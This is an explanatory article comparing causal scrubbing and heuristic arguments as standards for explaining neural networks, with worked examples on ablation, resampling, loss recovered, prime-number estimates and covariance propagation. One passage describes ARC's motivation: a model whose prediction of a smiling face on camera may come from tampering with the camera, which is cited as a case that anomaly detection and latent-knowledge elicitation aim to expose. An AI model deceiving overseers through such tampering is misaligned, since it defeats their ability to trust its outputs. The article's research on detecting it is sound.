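# Causal scrubbing and heuristic arguments as standards for explaining neural networks

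## What is being compared, and what is each meant to explain?

Causal scrubbing and heuristic arguments, both from 2022, are standards for judging whether an explanation of a neural network's behaviour is good enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, which is a kind of experiment. Researchers work out which internal values of the network should be interchangeable if their explanation is right, swap those values between inputs, and measure whether the network still behaves as before. Heuristic arguments, which come from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), are closer to a calculation. Researchers estimate what a network will do from its definition, treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them.

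Such standards are needed because of how neural networks are made. A network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Training nudges those numbers until the formula does well on a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the procedure that results. Anyone with the file can read every number and still not know why the network gives the answers it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's goal as providing intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a model's known but opaque details. Faithfulness is the hard part, because a clear explanation can be wrong, or right about only a small part of what the network does, and a researcher can't tell this from the explanation alone.

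### Networks, activations and behaviours

Both standards treat a network as a computational graph. Each node is a computation, and the arrows into it show which earlier results it uses. A node's activation is its value on a particular input. Activations change with the input, while the graph and the numbers learned in training stay fixed. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. A whole layer can be one node or be split into dozens, as long as the redrawn graph still computes the same function.

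The thing to be explained is an average. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a behaviour consists of a dataset D and a function f that assigns a number to each input x in it, and the target of the explanation is

E[f(x)], with x drawn at random from D.

Usually f is the loss, a number that gets larger as the model's prediction gets worse. One of Redwood's test cases is a small network that reads strings of parentheses and labels them balanced or unbalanced. Here f(x) is the loss on the string x, and the question is why the average loss is so low. The same setup works for narrower behaviours. For example, to study why a language model that has seen the word pair "A B" tends to predict B when A appears again, we can choose texts of that form for D and measure the loss on the last word.

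ARC's version is more general, since it covers any quantity that a formula defines. But ARC proposes to study the problem using, again, an average, the fraction of random inputs on which a logic circuit outputs 1.

### Independence and covariance

Two quantities X and Y are independent if learning the value of one gives no information about the other. The average of their product is then the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. The covariance is the difference between the two sides of this equation, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. It is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

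*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), the founding paper on heuristic arguments, includes a small circuit that shows how much a covariance can matter. The circuit takes three random bits. Two of its intermediate gates, X and Y, each output 1 on 3/8 of the possible inputs, and the final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. If X and Y were independent, the final gate would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 30/64, which is nearly twice the true figure of 16/64. The estimate is too high because X and Y share an input and so tend to output 1 together. Both do so on 16/64 of the inputs, compared with 9/64 under independence, which gives a covariance of 7/64.

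The same problem exists in a trained network, which has far more gates. An explanation that correctly describes X and Y individually but omits their correlation can be badly wrong about the network's behaviour.

### Ablation, and the case for resampling

The usual way to check an explanation is to disable a part of the network and watch what happens. This is ablation. If the part matters, performance should suffer, and if it does not, performance should hold. The method leaves open what to put in the place of the missing activation, and three answers are common:

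- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset.
- Resampling ablation replaces it with the activation that the same component has on another input, drawn at random from the dataset.

Zero and mean ablation were standard when Redwood Research began studying how to evaluate explanations of neural networks. Nanda and Lieberum had zeroed out certain frequencies in a network trained on modular addition to confirm that it relied on them. The team that traced how GPT-2 predicts which name completes a sentence had mean-ablated everything outside its proposed circuit.

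Redwood's case for resampling starts with what researchers mean by "this part doesn't matter." They usually mean that the task doesn't require any information the activation carries about the particular input. The network may still depend on the activation having its normal range and spread. The literal, stronger reading is that nothing downstream uses the activation at all. One could test that by replacing the activation with enormous numbers, but in practice this would wreck almost any network.

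Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next node squares whatever it receives. The square is always 1, so the sign has no effect on later computation. Zero ablation and mean ablation both replace the component's output with 0. The next node then outputs 0, which it never did in training, and the network's performance may collapse. The researcher would conclude that the component carries information the task needs. Resampling replaces the output with +1 or −1, so the square is still 1 and performance doesn't change. This shows that the rest of the network gets no information about the input from the component, even though deleting the component could break the network.

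Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches components off at random. Such a network may learn to use a backup whenever the main component's activation is zero. Zero ablation then triggers the backup, so performance holds and the main component looks unused. If the researcher instead substitutes the component's activation from a different input, the backup stays inactive and performance drops, correctly showing that the network uses the main component.

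Redwood objects that zero and mean ablation test a slightly different model from the one under study. They push activations to values that may never occur in the network, with unpredictable effects on measured performance, and they remove variation that the network may need. For example, a mean activation that happens to raise a model's numerical guesses will look harmful on data where the model already guesses too high, and helpful where it guesses too low. The same concern applies to causal tracing, an earlier method that corrupts activations with random noise. Noise that is small relative to the activation may have no effect.

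The argument for resampling seems sound for the claims that interpretability researchers tend to make. Causal scrubbing builds on it by performing at once all the resamplings that should be harmless if an explanation is correct. I don't read the argument as proof that resampling is right for every purpose, because zero ablation is the better experiment for testing whether an engineer could delete a component.

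### Proof and defeasible reasoning

Once a statement has a valid mathematical proof, no later discovery can make it false. Defeasible reasoning, by contrast, supports a conclusion based on what is known so far, and a further argument may overturn it.

Christiano and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. Near a large number N, about one integer in ln N is prime. If we don't know how x being prime is related to x + 1 being prime, the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N where both are prime. That number grows without limit, so the same reasoning gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility that someone would find a relation between the two events.

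Christiano and colleagues call the initial guess the presumption of independence. It is attractive because an estimate needs only the structure that people have noticed so far, whereas a proof has to rule out every other correlation or coincidence, which is usually far harder.

Redwood Research likewise thinks interpretability researchers will have to accept arguments about networks that later arguments might overturn. A good result under causal scrubbing is therefore provisional too.

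### Where the two standards came from

The two approaches are alike partly because Redwood drew on ARC's ideas. Redwood describes its outlook as "strongly influenced by ARC's work" on heuristic explanations of model behaviour, and thanks Christiano and Mark Xu for their insights. An earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls that ARC work unpublished, so the two groups shared ideas before ARC's paper came out. The draft also claims less than the final version about what defeasibility implies. It presents causal scrubbing as a way of evaluating particular considerations, and states that it does not offer a fully valid method for explaining a network automatically.

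The two groups, however, were trying to solve different problems. Redwood's problem was quality control. Interpretability researchers were choosing tests case by case to check their explanations. One team edited a fact inside GPT-2 and checked whether the model's outputs were consistent with the new version, while another gathered six separate lines of evidence for a single claim. To judge such work, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth. Redwood wanted something like property-based testing in software, where a program automatically checks whether code has a stated property, so that larger teams could study larger models without relying on one expert's judgement each time.

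ARC wanted a way to reason about models whose dangerous behaviour testing might miss. Developers learn about a network mainly by running it on examples, and Christiano and colleagues see three weaknesses in this: low-probability risks, unfamiliar kinds of input, and right answers that a model gives for an unexpected reason. As an example of the third, a model may predict that a smiling face will appear on camera either because a smiling person will be in the room or because someone will tamper with the camera, and the prediction looks the same either way. Telling such cases apart is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows but does not report. ARC's announcement of the paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describes the formalisation problem as central to ARC's approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Xu discussed a related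 use with the podcast host Daniel Filan (Filan, 2023). The hope is that formal heuristic arguments would supply a mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly", a case where a network produces its output in an abnormal way.

Existing methods looked unpromising to ARC for this job. Interpretability aims at human understanding, and it is unclear whether every network works in a way that people can understand. Formal verification demands certainty, and there may be no proof to find even for simple properties of very small networks. Christiano and colleagues sort the options in a two-by-two table, according to whether an argument suits a human reader or a mechanical checker, and whether its conclusion is final. Three of the four combinations have an entry:

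| Approach | Suited to | Could a later argument overturn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Checking by machine | No |
| Interpretability | Understanding by people | Yes |
| Formal heuristic argument | Checking by machine | Yes |

They leave the fourth cell, for a final result that people can understand, blank.

A formal heuristic argument would thus be mechanically checkable, like a proof, and open to revision, like an interpretability explanation. Causal scrubbing, which is not in the table, falls somewhere between interpretability and formal heuristic arguments. People devised and could follow the explanations Redwood tested in 2022, but a computer runs the test, and no one needs to understand the explanation being tested. Much of Redwood's interest was in testing explanations that no one understands, because the workings of a powerful model might be too complex for any explanation a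 person could follow.

The proposals were also at different stages. Redwood had an algorithm and ran it on two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. ARC had a problem statement, in which Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a good procedure for weighing heuristic arguments should have, but they knew of no procedure that had them all. This fits ARC's description of its theoretical work, in which it rejects an algorithm on paper as soon as it can see a plausible story of how the algorithm eventually breaks down. ARC accepts that this may lead it to reject methods that would work on realistic models.

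### What the comparison turns on

The first question is what counts as a complete explanation, since neither standard can require a full description of the network, which would just be the network again. Causal scrubbing compares the network's behaviour before and after the swaps, and the explanation passes if the average of f barely changes. A heuristic argument produces an estimate with no original run of the network to match, so the concern is whether an argument that nobody has yet made would change that estimate.

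The results of both methods therefore depend heavily on the correlations that an explanation omits. Causal scrubbing can break these correlations in the running network by taking two activations from unrelated inputs. The presumption of independence drops them from the calculation, as it did with the shared input in the three-bit circuit. Either way, omitting a correlation assumes that it doesn't affect the behaviour. Some correlations hurt a network's performance, and an explanation that ignores them may look better than it is.

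Many safety researchers care about explaining neural networks because of rare and worst-case failures. Let f be 1 when a model does something disastrous and 0 otherwise. If that happens on one input in a million, the average of f is 0.000001, and a test on a thousand random inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. Even an estimate of that average would be valuable. A worst-case claim is stronger, since it is true only if no input in some stated class causes the failure. An average over D cannot establish it when D leaves out inputs that could cause the failure. ARC names estimating rare failures as a main application of heuristic arguments. Redwood suggests that improved versions of causal scrubbing might one day be used to judge arguments about failures too rare, or too far from the training data, for random sampling to find.

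## How does causal scrubbing test a hypothesis?

Before running causal scrubbing, a researcher has to turn an informal explanation into a formal hypothesis. A program can then work out from the hypothesis which activations should be interchangeable. Redwood Research writes a hypothesis as a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the model, including the calculation of f. It must give the same result as f on every possible input.
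- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person could name, such as "the first number is greater than 3."
- c is a map that pairs each node of I with a node of G.

The map c must send different nodes of I to different nodes of G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have an arrow between the corresponding nodes. Both graphs accept the same inputs, and each has a single input node and a single output node. c maps the input node of I to that of G, and likewise for the output nodes. Under the hypothesis, any node or arrow of G with no counterpart in I doesn't matter for the behaviour.

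The map doesn't specify how a node of G encodes the feature it is paired with. It might pair node A with "the first number is greater than 3" without specifying which activations mean yes. The test only needs to group inputs by whether the answer is yes or no, because A's activations should be interchangeable within each group. Interchangeability is a weaker claim than that A represents the answer, and Redwood acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. For example, it can't distinguish "greater than 3" from "at most 3", because both split the inputs into the same two groups.

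### Which swaps a hypothesis permits

Redwood illustrates the method with inputs made of three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C process the numbers, D combines their results, and the output node compares D's output with the label to compute the loss. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D computes whether at least one of them does. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are irrelevant.

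The inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both have a first number greater than 3, so A's activations on them should be equivalent. While running the network on the first input, the researcher can replace A's activation with the one from the second, and the loss should stay about the same. D's activations should be interchangeable too, since at least one check succeeds on each input. B's should not, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a node that supposedly detects even inputs can take its activation from any other even input.

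The researcher can also replace anything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. A receives all three numbers, but only the first should matter, so the researcher can replace the second and third numbers entering A with those from any input in the dataset. The same goes for the first and third numbers entering B, and for everything entering C. The researcher can make all these replacements in one run, using a different input for each of the three nodes.

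### The full procedure

Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of swap throughout the network, working backwards from the output. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it.

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. For each parent that the hypothesis treats as important, draw a random input that gives the parent's partner in I the same value as the current reference input does. Use the new draw as the reference for that parent, and repeat the procedure from there.
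3. For the parents that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, draw one input with no restriction and use their activations on it.
4. Compute the node from the activations collected.

The table below traces one run from the reference input (5, 6, 7, True). The other inputs, except (8, 0, 4, True), are made up for illustration.

| Part of the network | Condition on the draw | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
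| Label | True, as in the reference input | (3, 9, 2, True) |
| D | At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 | (8, 0, 4, True) |
| A | First number exceeds 3, as in (8, 0, 4, True) | (4, 1, 9, True) |
| B | Second number does not exceed 3, as in (8, 0, 4, True) | (1, 2, 5, False) |
| C | None | (2, 7, 0, True) |
| First number entering A | Equals 4 | (4, 6, 2, True) |
| Other numbers entering A | None | (6, 3, 1, True) |
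| Second number entering B | Equals 2 | (0, 2, 3, False) |
| Other numbers entering B | None | (9, 5, 8, True) |

In the end, A works on the numbers (4, 3, 1), B on (9, 2, 8) and C on (2, 7, 0). None of these numbers comes from the original input (5, 6, 7, True). But if the hypothesis is right, A's check still succeeds, so D's activation still means "at least one" and the network still predicts True.

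B's answer has changed from yes to no, even though swapping B directly between the two original inputs was forbidden. The change is allowed here because A and B must both match D's new reference input, (8, 0, 4, True). The run therefore tests the claim that D depends only on whether a check succeeded, not on which check it was.

The program repeats this with many reference inputs and averages f over the runs to get the scrubbed expectation. If the hypothesis is accurate, the scrubbed expectation should be close to the ordinary average E[f(x)].

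### Why each path gets its own input

In an ordinary run, A, B and C all receive the same three numbers, so A can't receive (4, 3, 1) while B receives (9, 2, 8). Causal scrubbing avoids this limit by treating the graph as a tree with a separate copy of the input for each path to the output. Redwood calls this "treeifying" the graph. The program never builds the tree, because it can follow the paths one at a time.

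The algebra is easiest to see in Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, a later Redwood paper. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving every appearance its own variable produces the treeified version:

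G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

If all four variables have the same value, this is the original network. Suppose a researcher thinks f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output. She can test this by changing only x₃. If she replaced f₀'s output everywhere, she would also change f₀(x₁), which the network adds directly to its result. She then couldn't tell which of the two changes had caused a drop in performance.

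Path patching, the method Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues present, is a special case of causal scrubbing. It tests which paths matter but not what information they carry, so it needs only two inputs per run, one for the important paths and one for all the others. Causal scrubbing generally needs more because each claim about what a node represents requires sampling another input.

### Why all the swaps happen at once

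If a hypothesis is accurate, all the swaps it permits are harmless when made together, not just when made one at a time. Suppose two components carry the same fact and the next node can get it from either. A hypothesis that treats both as unimportant would pass if each were resampled separately, because the other would still supply the fact. Resampling both at once would expose the mistake.

Simultaneous swaps also give one number for the whole explanation. In a later comment on Redwood's post, one of the developers called this number the method's core contribution and could see no simpler way to get it. The program makes as many swaps as the hypothesis permits. The developers formalize this with a theorem that the resulting mixture of inputs has maximum entropy under certain constraints.

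More specific hypotheses face harder tests because they permit more swaps. If the hypothesis's graph had just one node, for "at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3," all the numbers entering the network would come from a single input such as (8, 0, 4, True). Splitting that node into two checks and an OR lets causal scrubbing mix numbers from different inputs. Researchers can therefore start with a broad claim, add detail, and see when performance falls. A hypothesis that treats everything as important permits almost no swaps, so it passes trivially.

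Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave behaviour unchanged. Other methods also make swaps that should change the output, and check whether it changes as predicted. When a reader suggested adding such swaps in the discussion of Redwood's post, someone replied that they might push the network into states it never normally reaches, so that even a correct hypothesis could fail. This concern partly applies to causal scrubbing as well, because it can also combine activations that never occur together on a real input.

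### Why the cost can explode

The program visits an important node once for every path from that node to the output, so in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of I. The two-layer network above has four paths. Each additional layer of the same kind doubles that number, because a path can go through the layer or around it, so a twenty-layer network has over a million. If a hypothesis treats all of these paths as important, each needs its own computation.

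Unimportant parts take less computation than important ones, because one ordinary run on a random input supplies all the activations that a node's unimportant parents need, with no further recursion. Testing a sparse hypothesis about a large network can therefore be practical even when testing a densely connected one about a much smaller network is not. Testing Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about its parenthesis classifier meant combining up to 51 inputs in a single run. Of these, 42 went to one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), one for each position in the string.

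*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes causal scrubbing as impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses because of the number of paths. The paper presents an automated search that builds on causal scrubbing but stays relatively efficient by considering only a small class of hypotheses. Path patching saves computation by using only two inputs, so a program can store an intermediate result and reuse it wherever the same calculation recurs.

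### Loss recovered

A scrubbed loss means little without something to compare it to. Chan and colleagues put it on a scale running from the loss with shuffled labels to the loss of the original model:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model) × 100%.

L_model is the original model's average loss, and L_scrubbed is its average loss after scrubbing. L_shuffled is the loss when researchers pair the model's outputs with labels at random.

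The zero point represents complete ignorance about why the model makes its guesses, when the only hypothesis someone could propose is that the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs. Scrubbing that hypothesis gives each input the output from another input chosen at random, which amounts to shuffling the labels.

Another possible zero point is the loss of a predictor that knows only how common each label is. This is usually lower, because such a predictor spreads its probability across the labels, whereas a shuffled model often gives a high probability to the wrong one. Suppose two labels are equally common and a model always gives the correct one a probability of 99%. Its loss is about 0.01, and shuffling the labels raises it to 2.31. Giving each label a probability of 50% would produce a loss of only 0.69. A scrubbed loss of 0.69 therefore counts as 70% recovered when measured against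 the shuffled loss, even though a predictor that ignores the input could match it.

If the scrubbed model is still 99% confident in every answer, a loss of 0.69 means that it is wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 50% after shuffling. The 70% therefore carries some information, but it isn't the share of the network that researchers understand. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn of the same problem with a closely related score, which can be near 100% even for a poor hypothesis when the network is usually right and very confident. They suggest that a uniform guess or the class frequencies might make a better baseline.

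The score can also fall below 0% or above 100%. It exceeds 100% if scrubbing removes something that was hurting the model, so that the scrubbed loss is lower than the original. It is negative if the scrubbed loss is higher than the shuffled one, perhaps because an unusual combination of activations makes the network confidently wrong. In the example above, a scrubbed loss of 2.5 would give a score of −8%. Chan and colleagues use the percentage as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses, and don't think it means much as a fraction.

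### Rewriting the network

Since G need not have the same parts as the model, researchers can redraw it so that the thing they want to make a claim about becomes a node. Common rewrites include:

- Splitting an attention layer into its heads, to claim that only some heads matter.
- Duplicating a node whose output goes to several places, so that each copy can have a different role.
- Merging several nodes that jointly compute one feature.
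- Splitting an activation into its component along a chosen direction and the remainder, to claim that only the chosen direction carries the feature.

The most flexible rewrite separates a prediction from its error. Let M(x) be the output of some component and φ(x) a researcher's formula for it. Then

M(x) = φ(x) + (M(x) − φ(x))

is true for any φ, however bad. The researcher claims that φ(x) matters and that the residual M(x) − φ(x) does not. Suppose the component's true output on some input is 8.3 and the formula predicts 8, leaving a residual of 0.3. Scrubbing can keep the 8 and add the residual from a random other input, say −0.2, for a total of 7.8. If the formula captures what the rest of the network uses, performance should hold. If it misses something important, that information is in the residual, and the swap destroys it.

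Redwood used this rewrite on its parenthesis classifier. The researchers proposed that one attention head computes the proportion of parentheses that are open, and that the part of the head's output that matters is a function of this proportion. They could then resample the rest of the output.

These rewrites let one algorithm test many kinds of claim. Hypotheses about heads, directions, word positions and numerical approximations all become statements about which nodes of G matter and what they represent. Redwood believes the format covers almost every hypothesis that interpretability researchers actually propose. But it also allows useless rewrites, such as a lookup table of every answer. Chan and colleagues call this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach."

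The freedom to rewrite also affects how the program should resample unimportant nodes. If a researcher splits an unimportant node into two that add up to the original, the pair should still be unimportant. This is guaranteed only if both take their activations from the same input. Otherwise the result could depend on whether the researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as eight. Causal scrubbing therefore uses one random input for all the unimportant parents of a given node. Path patching goes further and uses one input for all unimportant paths in the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues justify this with an example in which three nodes compute the same thing and a later node averages them. If the three nodes take different inputs, the average may be a value the network never produces when they share one, which could cause unusual behaviour later in the network.

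### Exact matches and continuous features

Causal scrubbing allows a swap at an important node only when the two inputs give its partner in I exactly the same value. This works well for yes-or-no features, which divide the dataset into large groups, but badly for continuous ones. If a node represents a temperature, an input at 20.13 degrees can't supply an activation for one at 20.14, though the two should be nearly interchangeable under any sensible version of the hypothesis. When no other input matches, the program can only draw the original input again, so the activation doesn't change and that part of the hypothesis goes untested.

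Very specific combinations of features cause the same difficulty. Redwood's example is a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text in the training data fits, so researchers would have nothing to swap it with. They would not need a match from the dataset if they could generate new inputs with the required properties.

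Redwood considers the exact-match rule inconsistent with how it uses the method. The rule is as strict as possible about which swaps count as harmless, yet Redwood accepts hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. Splitting off a residual helps with continuous features, because the program can resample the residual freely while φ(x) stays fixed. This tests whether the formula leaves anything out, but not whether inputs with similar feature values are interchangeable.

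Redwood also proposed a generalised causal scrubbing, in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each possible swap. For an input at 20.13 degrees, the program might often draw inputs within a tenth of a degree and rarely draw one at 25 degrees. Hypotheses would then vary continuously, so researchers could search for good ones with gradient descent, the gradual adjustment method used to train neural networks. Redwood had done only a little work with this version when it published the method, and some conceptual problems remained. One was how to combine two hypotheses, since there were several definitions and no obvious reason to prefer any of them.

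## How does a heuristic argument estimate what a network does?

A heuristic argument can estimate what a network does without running it, whereas causal scrubbing runs the network many times with altered activations. The argument starts with a default guess, and anyone who notices a relation between the quantities involved can use it to correct the guess. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers.

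### A default guess and its corrections

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but a short calculation estimates how many lie below a large number N. Christiano and colleagues multiply two probabilities of roughly 1/ln N, as with the consecutive integers earlier, and get about N/ln²N pairs.

This guess leaves out the fact that every prime except 2 is odd. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random integer, so the estimate doubles.

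Divisibility by 3 pulls it back down. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, 3 would divide neither of them with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In fact 3 divides neither only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3. That is three quarters of 4/9, so the estimate falls from 2 times the original guess to 1.5 times. The same reasoning for 5 brings it to about 1.41 times. Continuing through all the larger primes gives

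2C₂N/ln²N,

where C₂ ≈ 0.66 is the twin prime constant. The final estimate is about 30% above the first one. It appears to agree with counts of actual twin primes, but without a proof nobody can rule out a further correction.

Accounting for even numbers reduces the estimate to zero for the consecutive integers x and x + 1, but doubles it for twin primes. The starting estimate was the same in both cases, so it could not be used to predict which one would fall to zero.

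Successive corrections can also lower an estimate and then raise it. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Ruling out a = 6 by direct calculation lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution can be scaled up to make larger ones, so the cases aren't independent, and allowing for that gives 1.4%. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise the figure to 1.7% and then 2.2%. For n = 3, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 100%, which drops to zero once someone shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one and that there are no small ones.

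### The heuristic estimator and its desired properties

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and either reaches a verdict or returns none. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for heuristic arguments. Their heuristic estimator, written

Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ),

takes a formal definition of a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁ to πₙ. It always returns a best guess, even when the set is empty. It has to accept several arguments together because one may undercut another, whereas a single valid proof settles the matter. Finding the arguments is a separate job.

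*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the true value.

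The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a constant c is c.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y, given the same arguments.
- **Respect for proofs.** Any proof that X ≥ 0 can be turned into a heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- **Indifference to irrelevant arguments.** Adding an argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone.
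- **Invariance to repetition and order.** Only the set of arguments matters.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The fourth and sixth are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

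Even the modest-looking properties rule out some natural estimators. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, but defined in ways too complicated for us to prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2. Linearity requires them to add up to 1, because exactly one of the products equals 1 and so their sum is provably 1. A better default estimate would be 1/4 for each product.

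Christiano and colleagues deliberately do not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should move the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. This can happen by bad luck or because someone chose the arguments to mislead.

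Without the six properties, the basic definition of a heuristic estimator also covers programs that ARC would find unhelpful, such as one that runs a circuit on random inputs and averages the results. This estimate is often very reliable. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 most of the time. But the test doesn't explain why, and a circuit whose workings had been deliberately scrambled could give the same result. ARC wants a deductive estimate, one that follows from the circuit's definition.

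For example, suppose someone computes a thousand randomly chosen terms of a very long sum, and each is 7. An inductive estimate would treat the rest as probably about 7 too. A deductive estimate would change only those thousand terms and leave the others at their default until someone found a reason in their definitions to change them. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define this distinction formally. Requiring the estimating program to be deterministic doesn't capture the distinction, because a fixed list of random-looking inputs would work just as well as random ones and explain just as little.

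### Carrying averages through a circuit

To see how an estimator might work on something closer to a neural network, Christiano and colleagues use arithmetic circuits, which combine inputs and constants through addition and multiplication. Their example computes

(z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal inputs, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

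The simplest method, mean propagation, works through the circuit in order and estimates the mean of each node from the means of the nodes feeding into it. For a sum, it adds the means, which is always correct. For a product, it multiplies them, applying the presumption of independence. Here z₁ + z₂ has mean 0 and 1 + z₂ has mean 1, so the estimate for the output is 0 × 1 = 0.

The true answer is 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂². The first three terms average 0, and z₂² averages 1. Mean propagation omits this last contribution because it doesn't account for z₂ appearing in both brackets.

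Covariance propagation also keeps an estimate of the covariance between every pair of nodes. The mean of a product is then

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

which is exact if the means and the covariance are. In the example, z₂ has a covariance of 1 with itself, since that is just its variance. Adding a constant changes nothing, so 1 + z₂ has a covariance of 1 with z₂. Adding the independent input z₁ changes nothing either, so 1 + z₂ has a covariance of 1 with z₁ + z₂. The estimate for the output becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

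In a longer circuit the method also needs the covariance between a product XY and some other node W, and this depends on how all three vary together. Covariance propagation doesn't have that information, so it uses

Cov(XY, W) ≈ E[X]Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]Cov(X, W).

This would be exact if X, Y and W followed a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of a bell curve. Christiano and colleagues choose the Gaussian because it has the greatest entropy of any distribution with the given means and covariances, so it adds as little structure as possible beyond what the method already tracks. They also choose it because, when the real distribution isn't Gaussian, there is no obvious direction in which to adjust the guess. They report that covariance propagation often gives more reasonable results than mean propagation, but they can't prove that it is better in any general sense, and it is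 easy to build circuits on which it fails.

### An argument as a list of correlations

Covariance propagation tracks the covariance between every pair of nodes, so it doesn't use an argument. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, and a circuit with a thousand nodes has about half a million. In sparse covariance propagation, an argument is a list of pairs to track, and the method sets all other covariances to zero.

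For the circuit above, the list needs three entries: z₂ with itself, 1 + z₂ with z₂, and 1 + z₂ with z₁ + z₂. The method computes each covariance from the one before. If the list has only the last entry, the method uses zero for the missing covariance of 1 + z₂ with z₂, and the final estimate is 0 again, even though the list includes the pair of nodes that matters. So an argument has to include the whole chain that produces a correlation, starting with the shared input.

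Arguments are easy to combine here. If one person lists the first two pairs and another lists the third, the method takes all three and returns 1. Repeating or reordering the entries makes no difference. This perhaps shows most clearly what a heuristic argument about a network could be. The argument only specifies which correlations to calculate, without giving their values or the answer. The circuit's definition determines those values.

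### Interactions among three or more quantities

Pairwise covariances aren't always enough. Let W = z₁z₂, with the same inputs as before. W, z₁ and z₂ all have mean 0, and each pair has covariance 0. But the product of all three is z₁²z₂², which has mean 1. If a circuit computes W, multiplies it by z₁ and multiplies the result by z₂, covariance propagation estimates the mean output as 0.

Cumulants measure interactions of this kind. The cumulant of a single quantity is its mean, κ(X) = E[X], and the cumulant of a pair is its covariance, κ(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y). The cumulant of three quantities is whatever remains of the mean of their product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

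κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

For W, z₁ and z₂, every subtracted term is 0, so the third cumulant is 1.

In general, the mean of the product of n quantities is a sum over all the ways of splitting the quantities into groups, where each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. One way of splitting them puts all n quantities in a single group, so the rule defines the cumulant of that group in terms of the mean and the cumulants of smaller groups.

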